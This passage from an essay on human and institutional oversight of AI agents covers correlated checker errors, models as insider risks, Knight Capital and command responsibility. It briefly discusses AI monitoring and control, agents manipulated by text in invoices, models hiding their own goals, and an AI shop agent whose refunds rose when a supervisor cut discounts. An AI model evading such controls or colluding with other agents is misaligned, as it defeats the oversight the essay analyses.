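With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second agent then catches only 45% of what the first one missed, rather than 90%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of realistic correlations. Across four sets of questions that asked small models for rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 between different models, and at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model. If misses on invoices correlated to the same degree, two checkers would do this well on 200 bad invoices:

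| Checkers | Correlation | Both miss | Bad invoices paid, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | – | – | 20 |
| Two agents with independent misses | 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Two different models, low estimate | 0.37 | 4.3% | 9 |
| Two different models, high estimate | 0.60 | 6.4% | 13 |
| The same model twice, low estimate | 0.73 | 7.6% | 15 |
| The same model twice, high estimate | 0.91 | 9.2% | 18 |

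The table is only a rough guide, because the models were small and the correlations measure how far off their estimates were rather than whether they missed an error. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a second copy of the payments agent would add much.

A model from a different supplier may be a better second checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make the same mistakes more often when they share a developer or underlying design. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, so the advantage may depend on the task. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests that a company buying two excellent models may get less variety than it expects.

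Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The manufacturer could try to use that last figure by holding a payment whenever any model objects, but this would cause false alarms. If each of 15 models independently objects to 2% of good invoices, at least one will object to 1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26% of them, which would hold up more than 150 of the 600 invoices each day. Two models would hold up about 24, which the clerk might just manage if the finance director relaxed some of the other rules.

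Giving the second checker a different task or different information may be more useful. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a test of this on software specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. Models wrote pairs of specifications in either one formal language or two. Using two languages lowered the rate of shared errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. These gains are modest, but both specifications still came from the same description of the task. A second checker with its own source of information, such as the factory's production schedule, might add more.

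Anthropic tried having one agent supervise another in Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic added an AI "CEO" to set goals and approve strategies. The CEO cut discounts by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. This shows that a supervisor can restrict one way of giving money away while allowing another. Both agents used the same model, but one shop isn't enough evidence to tell how much that contributed to the result.

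A human clerk probably misses different errors than the agent does. The company can lose that advantage by showing the clerk the agent's explanation first, since people in the web-browsing experiment accepted wrong answers when the process looked reasonable. It would be safer for the clerk to look at the invoice and the order before seeing the agent's conclusion.

### Agents as insiders

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies should apply these controls to advanced models, treating them like powerful insiders. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage this risk with people by establishing each person's identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity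 and containing the damage they could do.

Nadella mainly recommends separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company can buy a very capable model without letting the model or its vendor decide what the model may do. He accepts that models can test each other, but warns that one opaque model watching another leaves the company with "nested black boxes". He therefore wants companies to keep controls outside the model, prevent any model from verifying its own work, and ensure an authorized person can stop a model mid-task.

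Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells both AI agents and security software. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) makes a similar point, warning that agents at work could turn against the companies using them. The advice is still good, regardless of whose products a company buys. Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026) explains it with the example of an analyst who doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account just for being brilliant. Different people assess the analyst's ability and decide who has the authority to move money.

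The comparison with insiders has limits. Fifty clerks notice different things, so a fraudster who fools one may not fool the next. Fifty copies of an agent are more alike, so wording that gets a false invoice past one may well work on the rest. A company also can't remove the problem by replacing an agent with another copy of itself, as it can by firing a dishonest clerk.

Some controls work partly because people fear the consequences of breaking them. A clerk who wants to pay a fake supplier has to ask a colleague in purchasing to register it. The colleague might report the request, and both could lose their jobs or go to prison. That risk probably prevents many thefts that nobody would have detected. Agents have no jobs or freedom to lose, so the same penalties would not deter them if text in an invoice led one agent to ask another for help.

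Spending limits, a locked supplier register and reconciliation (comparing two records that should agree) work even on someone who does not fear punishment. Codes of conduct, disciplinary rules and signed declarations depend heavily on that fear. Audits depend on it in part, because they find errors no matter who made them, but the prospect of an audit deters only someone who cares about being caught. Since an agent may not fear punishment, its signed statement that it followed the rules is very little evidence that it did, unless other records confirm it.

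With the payments agent, the manufacturer loses a deterrent but also has less need for one, because an agent has no debts to pay or lifestyle to support. The remaining dangers are mostly mistakes and manipulation by outsiders, and the threat of dismissal never protected very well against either. The loss would be more serious with a model that pursued its own goals and could hide them, because the company would then have an untrustworthy insider it couldn't deter.

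Fear of punishment can still influence the people who work with the agent. COSO's Principle 5, on accountability, includes consequences for negligent oversight of an AI system. Those consequences need to be set carefully, because a payments manager who expects punishment for any error has a reason not to report it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is a well-documented case of a company whose automated software acted faster than its controls could respond. The software followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, but it placed orders without anyone approving each one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

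Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

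In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of August 1, the new setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

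Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account collecting the unwanted trades, which could have contained the loss, but it hadn't linked the limit to any control that would stop orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a working limit would have stopped orders in about a second. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

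Staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, brokers must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders exceeding preset financial limits. They must also review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight was the first company the SEC penalized under the rule. It paid $12 million, far less than its trading loss.

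The case supports automatic limits more clearly than it supports oversight committees. The manufacturer's equivalent would be software that compares the day's payments with the day's approved invoices and stops the agent if it has overpaid. Someone would also need to be responsible for reading the agent's warnings and have the authority to switch it off.

Knight's failure also supports individual review when the reviewer's task is small and well defined. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. A second technician would have had to inspect eight servers once, with a clear idea of what should be on them, which is far easier than approving the four millionth trade or the 600th invoice of the day. Missing checks are always easier to identify afterward, but a second look at a major software change is not an unusual precaution.

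### Box-ticking and management override

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's internal controls before the market access rule took effect and concluded that they were adequate. The SEC found that the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

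In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used test data for live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but failed to consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the required certificate. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake that the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed statements in a report with a similar mistake. The nine signatures added very little protection because none of the signers had properly tested the system they were vouching for.

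One dramatic failure can't show how well internal controls usually work, since nobody investigates the accidents that controls prevent. In 2008, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues found broader and more encouraging evidence when they compared American companies that had reported weaknesses in their internal controls with companies that hadn't. The companies with weaknesses had less reliable accounting estimates, and reliability improved when auditors confirmed that a company had fixed the weaknesses. The errors went in both directions, which suggests honest mistakes more than deliberate attempts to inflate profits. Honest mistakes are also the manufacturer's main risk from its agent. However, companies that repair their controls may also make other changes, so the repairs may not explain all of the improvement.

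Controls are weaker against the people in charge of them, because a senior manager can bypass a control or order someone else to, which is called management override. In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, discovered that executives had hidden about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs by having accountants record them as investments. Some accountants had objected but made the entries anyway. Separation of duties failed because everyone involved answered to the same executives, and the fraud came out because the auditors kept investigating.

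Agents could make this kind of fraud easier. An executive who wants a false entry has to persuade an accountant, who may refuse, resign or later testify. A finance director who wants to pay a friend's company might only have to change the payments agent's settings. The agent may refuse an obviously dishonest instruction, but it cannot know that a new supplier belongs to the director's friend.

COSO's recommendation that several people approve configuration changes would help, provided that they don't all report to the finance director. The manufacturer could require the head of purchasing to approve any change to the agent's limits or payees, and have the software notify the board's audit committee whenever someone makes one. The director could still pressure the head of purchasing, but would again need another person's help, and the committee would know that something had changed.

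## Command responsibility as a model

Internal control divides a job among several people, so when it fails, it can be hard to say who should have prevented the failure. In military law, by contrast, the doctrine of command responsibility makes an individual superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine requires a general in charge of 100,000 soldiers to keep the army under control, but not to watch each soldier, which would be impossible.

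Command responsibility applies when a commander did not order a massacre but did too little to stop it, whereas ordering one makes the commander directly responsible.

### The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines from October 1944 until he surrendered in September 1945. American prosecutors listed 123 crimes or groups of crimes by his troops, including the killing of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. His lawyers hardly disputed that the crimes had happened. According to the law report *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, the evidence on whether he had known of or approved the crimes was conflicting.

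The prosecutors therefore charged Yamashita with failing to control his troops. They argued that he must have known about crimes on such a scale, and that if he didn't, he hadn't tried hard enough to find out. Yamashita replied that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had taken over troops he didn't know. The prosecutors answered that a general who can't control his army should tell his superiors, so that they can replace him.

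A US military commission in Manila convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita in December 1945 and sentenced him to death. The commission called it "absurd" to treat a commander as a murderer because one soldier commits a murder. But it held that a commander may be criminally liable when such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them.

In *In re Yamashita* (1946), the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The majority held that Yamashita had an "affirmative duty" to take measures that were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. It didn't review the evidence. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had destroyed Yamashita's ability to control his army and were now condemning him for losing control of it. The US Army executed him on February 23, 1946.

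The Yamashita case is good authority for a commander's duty to control subordinates, but a poor model for judging whether someone has met that duty. The commission never clearly found that Yamashita knew about the crimes, and his lawyers complained that it had sentenced him to hang for ordinary negligence. Justice Murphy objected that Yamashita was held responsible for failing to control his troops after the enemy had disrupted his command. That objection has much less force for a company, because the manufacturer itself assigned one clerk to check 600 invoices a day.

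### What the treaties require

In 1977, governments wrote command responsibility into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. *Article 86* (1977), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), doesn't excuse superiors for a subordinate's violation if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and didn't do everything feasible to prevent or repress it. Article 87 sets out the duties behind this liability, requiring commanders to prevent violations, stop them where necessary, report them to the authorities and make sure their troops know the law.

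Article 28 of the ICC's *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is more detailed. Its main elements are:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The superior knew about the crime, or the law treats the superior as if they had known.
3. The superior failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation.

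Effective control means a real ability to prevent and punish crimes. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* (2014) explains that rank doesn't determine who has it, because someone with no formal position may. It also stresses that command responsibility isn't strict liability, which would make superiors liable even if they had done nothing wrong.

The second element differs for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if, in the circumstances, they should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior is liable only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* calls this a higher standard for civilians, meaning it is harder for prosecutors to meet. The crimes must also concern activities within the civilian superior's responsibility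 and control.

Suppose a report of killings sits unopened on a superior's desk for a month. A military commander could easily be liable, because a competent commander would have read it. A civilian superior who didn't know what was in the report has a much better defense, though probably not if they left it unopened to avoid finding out.

### How much a commander has to do

The words "necessary and reasonable" are the hardest to apply. The best-known decision on them concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese armed movement, the MLC, and sent its troops into the Central African Republic in 2002. The troops murdered, raped and looted there, and ICC trial judges convicted Bemba as their commander in 2016.

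The ICC's appeal judgment (2018) lists eight measures Bemba took in response to the crimes, including two inquiries, a fact-finding mission, a court-martial and a letter to the United Nations' representative. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate. One inquiry did not pursue reports of rape and led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for taking minor items and small sums of money. During the fact-finding mission, armed MLC soldiers moved among the people being interviewed. The trial judges concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect his movement's image.

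They also said he could have trained and supervised his troops properly, given clearer orders, investigated fully, removed offenders, kept the troops away from civilians and shared information with the local authorities.

The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. They held that the trial judges had misjudged his motives and paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate in a foreign country. According to a passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), a court can't fault a commander's measures merely because others carried them out badly. A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to leave it free to do its work.

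The decision was controversial. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction (ICC, 2018). A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the majority set a low standard, though the words "all" and "necessary" should set a high one. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* argues that motives can help show whether a measure was reasonable.

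Amnesty's point seems right, within limits. A commander who investigates only to protect the army's reputation may still investigate thoroughly. The motive matters when it narrows the inquiry, for example to looting when witnesses have reported rape.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. Diplomats at the United Nations have debated whether the law should require "meaningful human control" over them, but disagree about what the phrase means. Some governments may read it as direct human control of every action. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

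Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes a definition. Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, so meaningful human control should be the control that a commander needs to command responsibly. This has three parts:

- Commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do, and pass this on to their forces.
- They can limit at least when and where it operates.
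- They can effectively investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks but sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for one. To use invented numbers, suppose it hits every tank and 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees. On a road through a town, it meets 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, so it hits 10 civilian vehicles on average, and a third of its attacks are mistakes. On an empty stretch of the same road at night, it meets 20 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, so it hits an average of one civilian vehicle every two nights, and about one attack in 41 is a mistake. By limiting where and when the weapon is used, the commander has reduced the expected harm to civilians by 95% without making the weapon more accurate.

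If the weapon is used closer to the town, the commander may also need to mark areas it can't fire on, such as hospitals, or have a person supervise it. If an enemy could jam the supervisor's connection, the commander should decide beforehand whether the weapon keeps operating or stops when the connection fails.

This is a sensible account of control, and it requires much more than a person pressing "approve". Its weak point is the first part, because commanders learn what a weapon can do mostly from tests, and an enemy who learns how it recognizes tanks will try to fool it. A weapon with a 1% error rate in tests may soon do worse in a war. The payments agent has a similar problem with fraudsters.

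*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) applies the doctrine to software that recommends targets for people to approve. Its main case is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. According to press reports cited in the paper, Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants and was wrong up to 10% of the time. Analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the reports in 2024 and said that its analysts must examine every target independently.

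If the figures are right, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and up to 3,700 of the men would be on the list by mistake. The clerk who has to check all 600 invoices has 48 seconds for each, more than twice the roughly 20 seconds the analyst has for each name.

Scharf and Bazzy argue that blaming only the analysts would leave the review procedure unchanged. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate" and adapt a commander's three traditional duties. The duty to train becomes a duty to design and test the system. The duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to halt it. The duty to discipline applies to the people responsible for the system, because software can't be blamed.

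The paper's argument works best for mistakes caused by the procedure. It adds less in another of the paper's examples, an Israeli strike on a Hamas commander that also killed more than 125 civilians. Software estimated where he was, but officers approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. Any liability would be direct, because the officers made that decision knowing the likely harm.

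### A subordinate that commits no crime

The most serious legal objection is that command responsibility requires someone else to have committed a crime. Article 28 covers crimes committed by a commander's forces, and most war crimes require intent and knowledge. Software that misidentifies a shelter as a weapons store has neither, and the officer who relied on it may have made an honest mistake, so there may be no crime for which a commander could be liable. Scharf and Bazzy cite legal scholar Guido Acquaviva's warning that this could leave a responsibility gap.

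Calling the software a "digital subordinate" doesn't make its acts crimes. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest treating people as accessories to the software's acts. Their precedent is Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014. He had supplied weapons and helped coordinate an attack on a village, knowing that crimes were likely. But the people Katanga helped meant to commit crimes. Software has no such intent, so there is still no crime to which anyone could be an accessory.

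A better reply is to punish commanders for their own failures. The US Supreme Court described the charge against Yamashita roughly this way, as a breach of his duty to control his troops. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* adds that commanders' duties go further than their criminal liability, so a commander can violate the law of war without committing a war crime. On this view, deploying a badly tested weapon near a town is wrong whether or not the weapon can commit a crime.

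International courts might not be able to convict anyone for this kind of negligence under the present treaties. Scharf and Bazzy don't want to reopen the treaties because they doubt that governments would accept new limits and fear that renegotiation might weaken the existing ones. A country could still make it an offense in its own military law.

Another, smaller objection is that punishing offenders is one of a commander's main duties, and nobody can punish a machine. Punishment after a war crime is partly meant to give victims justice, and switching off a machine can't do that. But it is also meant to prevent further crimes, which a commander can do by withdrawing the machine or restricting its use. Commanders can still punish the people who misused it.

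### Errors that nobody foresaw

A commander can't be expected to prevent what no one could have predicted. An AI system may do something that never came up in testing, and even its developers may be unable to explain why.

Miller accepts that a commander wouldn't be liable for an unforeseeable error, and compares such an error to a guidance fault that sends a satellite-guided bomb astray. The first such accident probably isn't a violation, but the commander then has to investigate and take reasonable steps to prevent another. A commander who keeps using the bomb in the same way without investigating could be criminally liable.

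This is a good reply, but it leaves open what counts as the same error. Suppose the payments agent matches surplus bearings to an old order in March, pays a freight charge twice in April and misreads a currency in May. Each error is a surprise when described in that much detail, but not when described simply as a wrong payment, because everyone knew that the agent would make some wrong payments.

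The useful description is in between, at the level where someone can fix the problem. After the March error, the payments manager could stop the agent from matching invoices to orders more than 90 days old. If the agent later wastes money on surplus gaskets in the same way, the manager should have prevented it. But the manager could not have foreseen the misread currency from the March error.

Miller also thinks investigators will need AI systems whose reasoning people can review. Without them, commanders would have to restrict a weapon severely or stop using it. This may be right for weapons, but the requirement is too strict for payments, where the 90-day rule works even if nobody finds out why the agent chose the old order.

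### The people who buy the system

Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to software developers and to the procurement officers who buy equipment for the armed forces. They argue that both act as commanders in practice because they shape what the software does. A developer chooses the training data, and a procurement officer may buy a system despite knowing that it often misidentifies civilians.

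Command responsibility is an attractive model because it places responsibility on the people who chose the software and set the pace, and who had time to think about those decisions. An analyst with 20 seconds per target made neither choice. Green made a similar argument about Detroit's police chief, who chose to use facial recognition knowing how often it was wrong.

But most procurement officers lack the effective control that the doctrine requires. Effective control means being able to prevent and punish crimes, and an official who signed a purchase contract two years ago usually can't stop an attack today. Calling everyone a commander also makes it harder to tell who should have acted. Scharf and Bazzy themselves mention the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute that nobody seems to have done enough to deserve blame.

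It would be better to hold buyers liable for their own failures, such as ignoring bad test results or passing on false claims about the system's reliability. Miller takes roughly this approach with senior officers. If a commander misuses a weapon because headquarters overstated its accuracy, a higher commander may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The lower commander may also be liable if they should have known better.

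### The payments manager as commander

At the manufacturer, the payments manager runs the agent and is the closest equivalent to a field commander. The finance director is one level up. The comparison concerns how a company might assign duties and doesn't equate a wrong payment with a war crime.

| Element | Military commander | Payments manager | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Can give orders, stop crimes and punish offenders | Can hold payments, restrict the agent and switch it off | Well, if the manager really has these powers |
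| Knowledge | Knew or should have known | Saw, or should have seen, the exceptions, complaints and audit results | Well for repeated errors, badly for a first surprise |
| Prevention | Trains troops and limits where they operate | Tests the agent and limits its suppliers, amounts and hours | Very well, because software can enforce the limits |
| Punishment | Sends offenders for trial | Corrects or withdraws the agent, and reports misconduct by staff | Only partly |
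| Underlying wrong | A subordinate's crime | Usually an honest mistake | Badly in criminal law, but a company's own rules don't need a crime |

Control is the first thing to check. Under the military doctrine, an owner who needs IT's permission to change or stop the agent would lack effective control and so wouldn't be responsible as a commander. If the manufacturer wants to hold the payments manager responsible, it has to give the manager a working off switch and the authority to use it, even on a busy Friday when suppliers are waiting to be paid.

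The company also has to choose a standard of knowledge. A payments manager is a civilian, but the military standard seems better. At Knight Capital, staff didn't usually read the 97 emails that mentioned the fault. It would be hard to show that anyone consciously disregarded them, as the civilian standard requires, but whoever was responsible for the system should have known about them, which is enough under the military standard. The civilian standard would also give managers a reason not to read reports.

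The military standard is harsh if the penalties are severe. According to the ICRC, international tribunals weigh a commander's responsibility against the gravity of the crimes, but a company can impose much milder penalties. If a manager overlooks one warning among hundreds, giving them better reports might be more useful than a reprimand.

In the Bemba case, the defendant's lawyers complained that the trial judges had used hindsight to list the measures he could have taken, and that he had no chance to respond to the list. A company can avoid this by listing the manager's duties before anything goes wrong. For the payments agent, the list might say that the manager reads the exception report every day, tests the agent after each update, and stops it if it pays the same invoice twice. After a loss, the finance director can check what the manager did against the list.

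The appeal judges' point about independent inquiries also applies. If the manager asks an auditor to examine the agent and the auditor misses a fault, the company shouldn't blame the manager for that alone. It would be different if the manager had told the auditor to look only at payments above $5,000 when most complaints were about smaller ones.

Distance is a weaker excuse for the manager than it was for Bemba. The agent may run on a vendor's servers, and the vendor may refuse to hand over its records, which limits what the manager can investigate. But the manufacturer chose the vendor and signed the contract, so whoever agreed to those terms should answer for that limit.

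Miller's limits on time and place are easy to copy. The agent already pays only registered suppliers, and the manager could also limit it to paying between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., when someone is there to stop it. If it loses its connection to the software that checks its permissions, it should stop paying, because a late payment is usually a much smaller problem than an unchecked one.

The doctrine's treatment of causation doesn't carry over neatly. Article 28 applies to crimes that happen "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly, while earlier tribunals, according to the ICRC, required no direct causal link. If a manager skips the daily report and the agent then makes a bad payment that the report wouldn't have revealed, skipping it didn't cause the loss. The company can still discipline the manager for skipping the report, and it should do the same on days when nothing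 goes wrong, so that punishment doesn't depend mostly on luck.

### Control higher up, with a name attached

The doctrine of command responsibility supports part of the case for institutional oversight. It doesn't require commanders to watch every act. They are judged on training, orders, limits, reporting and investigation, which are mostly features of an organization. By that standard, a manager who personally approved all 600 invoices but never tested the agent would have overseen it badly.

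Command responsibility makes an individual liable. The commission in Manila tried Yamashita, not the Fourteenth Army Group, and under the Rome Statute a commander's liability depends on what that commander knew and did. Institutions can be liable as well as the commander. Yamashita's prosecutors noted that governments already paid damages for their soldiers' wrongs, and argued that this was no reason to excuse the general.

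Command responsibility is therefore a good argument for moving control up the hierarchy, but not for replacing personal responsibility with a committee or a policy document. Miller notes that it applies at every level of command, so the finance director can't avoid responsibility by naming the payments manager as the agent's owner.

It is less clear that the threat of liability makes commanders more careful. These cases show how courts assign blame after atrocities, but they can't show how many the doctrine has prevented. Bemba's acquittal also shows how hard it can be to prove that a distant superior did too little. A company has an easier task because it doesn't have to wait for a disaster to check whether its managers read their reports and run their tests.

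The prosecutors' argument that Yamashita should have told his superiors he had lost control may be the most useful for a company. If the payments manager finds that one clerk can't handle the agent's exceptions, the manager should tell the finance director in writing. The director then knows about the problem too, and has to hire another clerk or give the agent less to do.

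## Who answers when an agent causes harm

A written warning to the finance director determines who inside the company has to act next, but not who owes money to an outsider the agent has already harmed. The loan-servicing agent whose reviewer went through 300 proposals a day is a better example here than the payments agent, because its mistakes harm customers. Suppose 299 of one day's proposals are fine and the other freezes the account of a woman who has made every payment on time. Her rent payment bounces and her landlord charges her a late fee.

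The reviewer's task was to check the proposal. Being answerable means owing an explanation, and accepting criticism if the explanation is poor. The reviewer can say what was on the screen, but only the head of loan servicing can explain why one person had 300 proposals to check in an eight-hour day, which left 96 seconds for each. Legal liability means a court or regulator can make somebody pay compensation or a fine, or send them to prison. A party that did nothing wrong can still be liable, as when an employer pays for damage a careless employee causes at work.

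### Nobody, everybody or the wrong person

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody may deserve blame for what a learning machine does. On this view, people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. That division fails when the machine keeps learning. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and the company loses money, but the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay.

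The argument is convincing for a single act but much weaker for the decision to use the agent. If the lender's tests showed that one proposal in 300 was harmful, then over 250 working days the agent would propose about 250 harmful freezes. Anyone could have estimated that number in advance, though not which customers would be affected. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly argues that companies control whether to deploy agents and how much risk to tolerate, even though they don't fully control how the agents behave.

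When an agent makes a kind of error that no reasonable test would have found, there is still no one to blame, but someone can compensate the customer. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

Matthias also dismisses the idea of having a human expert supervise every machine, because anyone who could do that wouldn't need the machine. This goes too far, since checking a proposal can be much quicker than preparing one. But a reviewer who has 96 seconds per proposal is probably responsible in name only.

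The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, arises when several people each had some control over what went wrong. At the lender, a clerk might have recorded the customer's payment a day late. An engineer connected the agent to an old copy of the accounts, the vendor's software was too quick to flag payments as missed, and a manager set the quota of 300. Then the reviewer clicked "approve". If any of them had acted differently, the customer might have kept her account.

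Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, expect agents to make it harder to find out who was at fault. A single job may pass through a model, connecting software, outside tools and sub-agents that different companies maintain, and the logs that would show what went wrong may belong to one of those companies. The paper reports the conclusions of a workshop with 30 experts, so it offers informed opinion and doesn't measure how often investigators fail to identify who was responsible.

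*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a third problem, in which people blame the wrong person. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over the technology.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to stop the reactor. Yet headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but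 still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The operators did make mistakes, and so did the safety driver in another of Elish's cases, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A person can therefore be partly at fault and still take far more than a fair share of the blame.

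### The reviewer's share

If the lender responds to the frozen account only by disciplining the reviewer, it has created a moral crumple zone. The reviewer's approval is the easiest part of the incident to find because it has a name and a time attached.

Missing one harmful proposal is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. A reviewer who matched the 60% catch rate of the best group in Yan's experiment would still approve about 100 of the 250 harmful proposals in a year. The lender would need other evidence to blame the reviewer fairly, such as a record that they approved 80 proposals in two minutes on a quiet afternoon, or that they saw the customer's payment on the screen and ignored it.

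The problem of many hands describes how the freeze happened, but it does little to excuse the lender. The manager, the engineer, the clerk and the reviewer all worked for the lender, which also chose the vendor. Each share of the responsibility may be small, but the lender bears nearly all of them together. The responsibility gap hardly applies here, since wrong freezes were predictable. It would apply better if the agent had harmed customers in a way that nobody had connected with loan servicing.

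### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that assesses borrowers would probably count as high-risk. One that only services existing loans is harder to classify, and the manufacturer's payments agent very likely does not count.

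Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this clause, which is unusual because it writes a psychological tendency into law. Awareness may not help much, since a warning didn't stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from following a discriminatory AI.

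For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the law requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This is a form of separation of duties, though governments can waive it for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. The deployer is otherwise free to organize the work as it likes.

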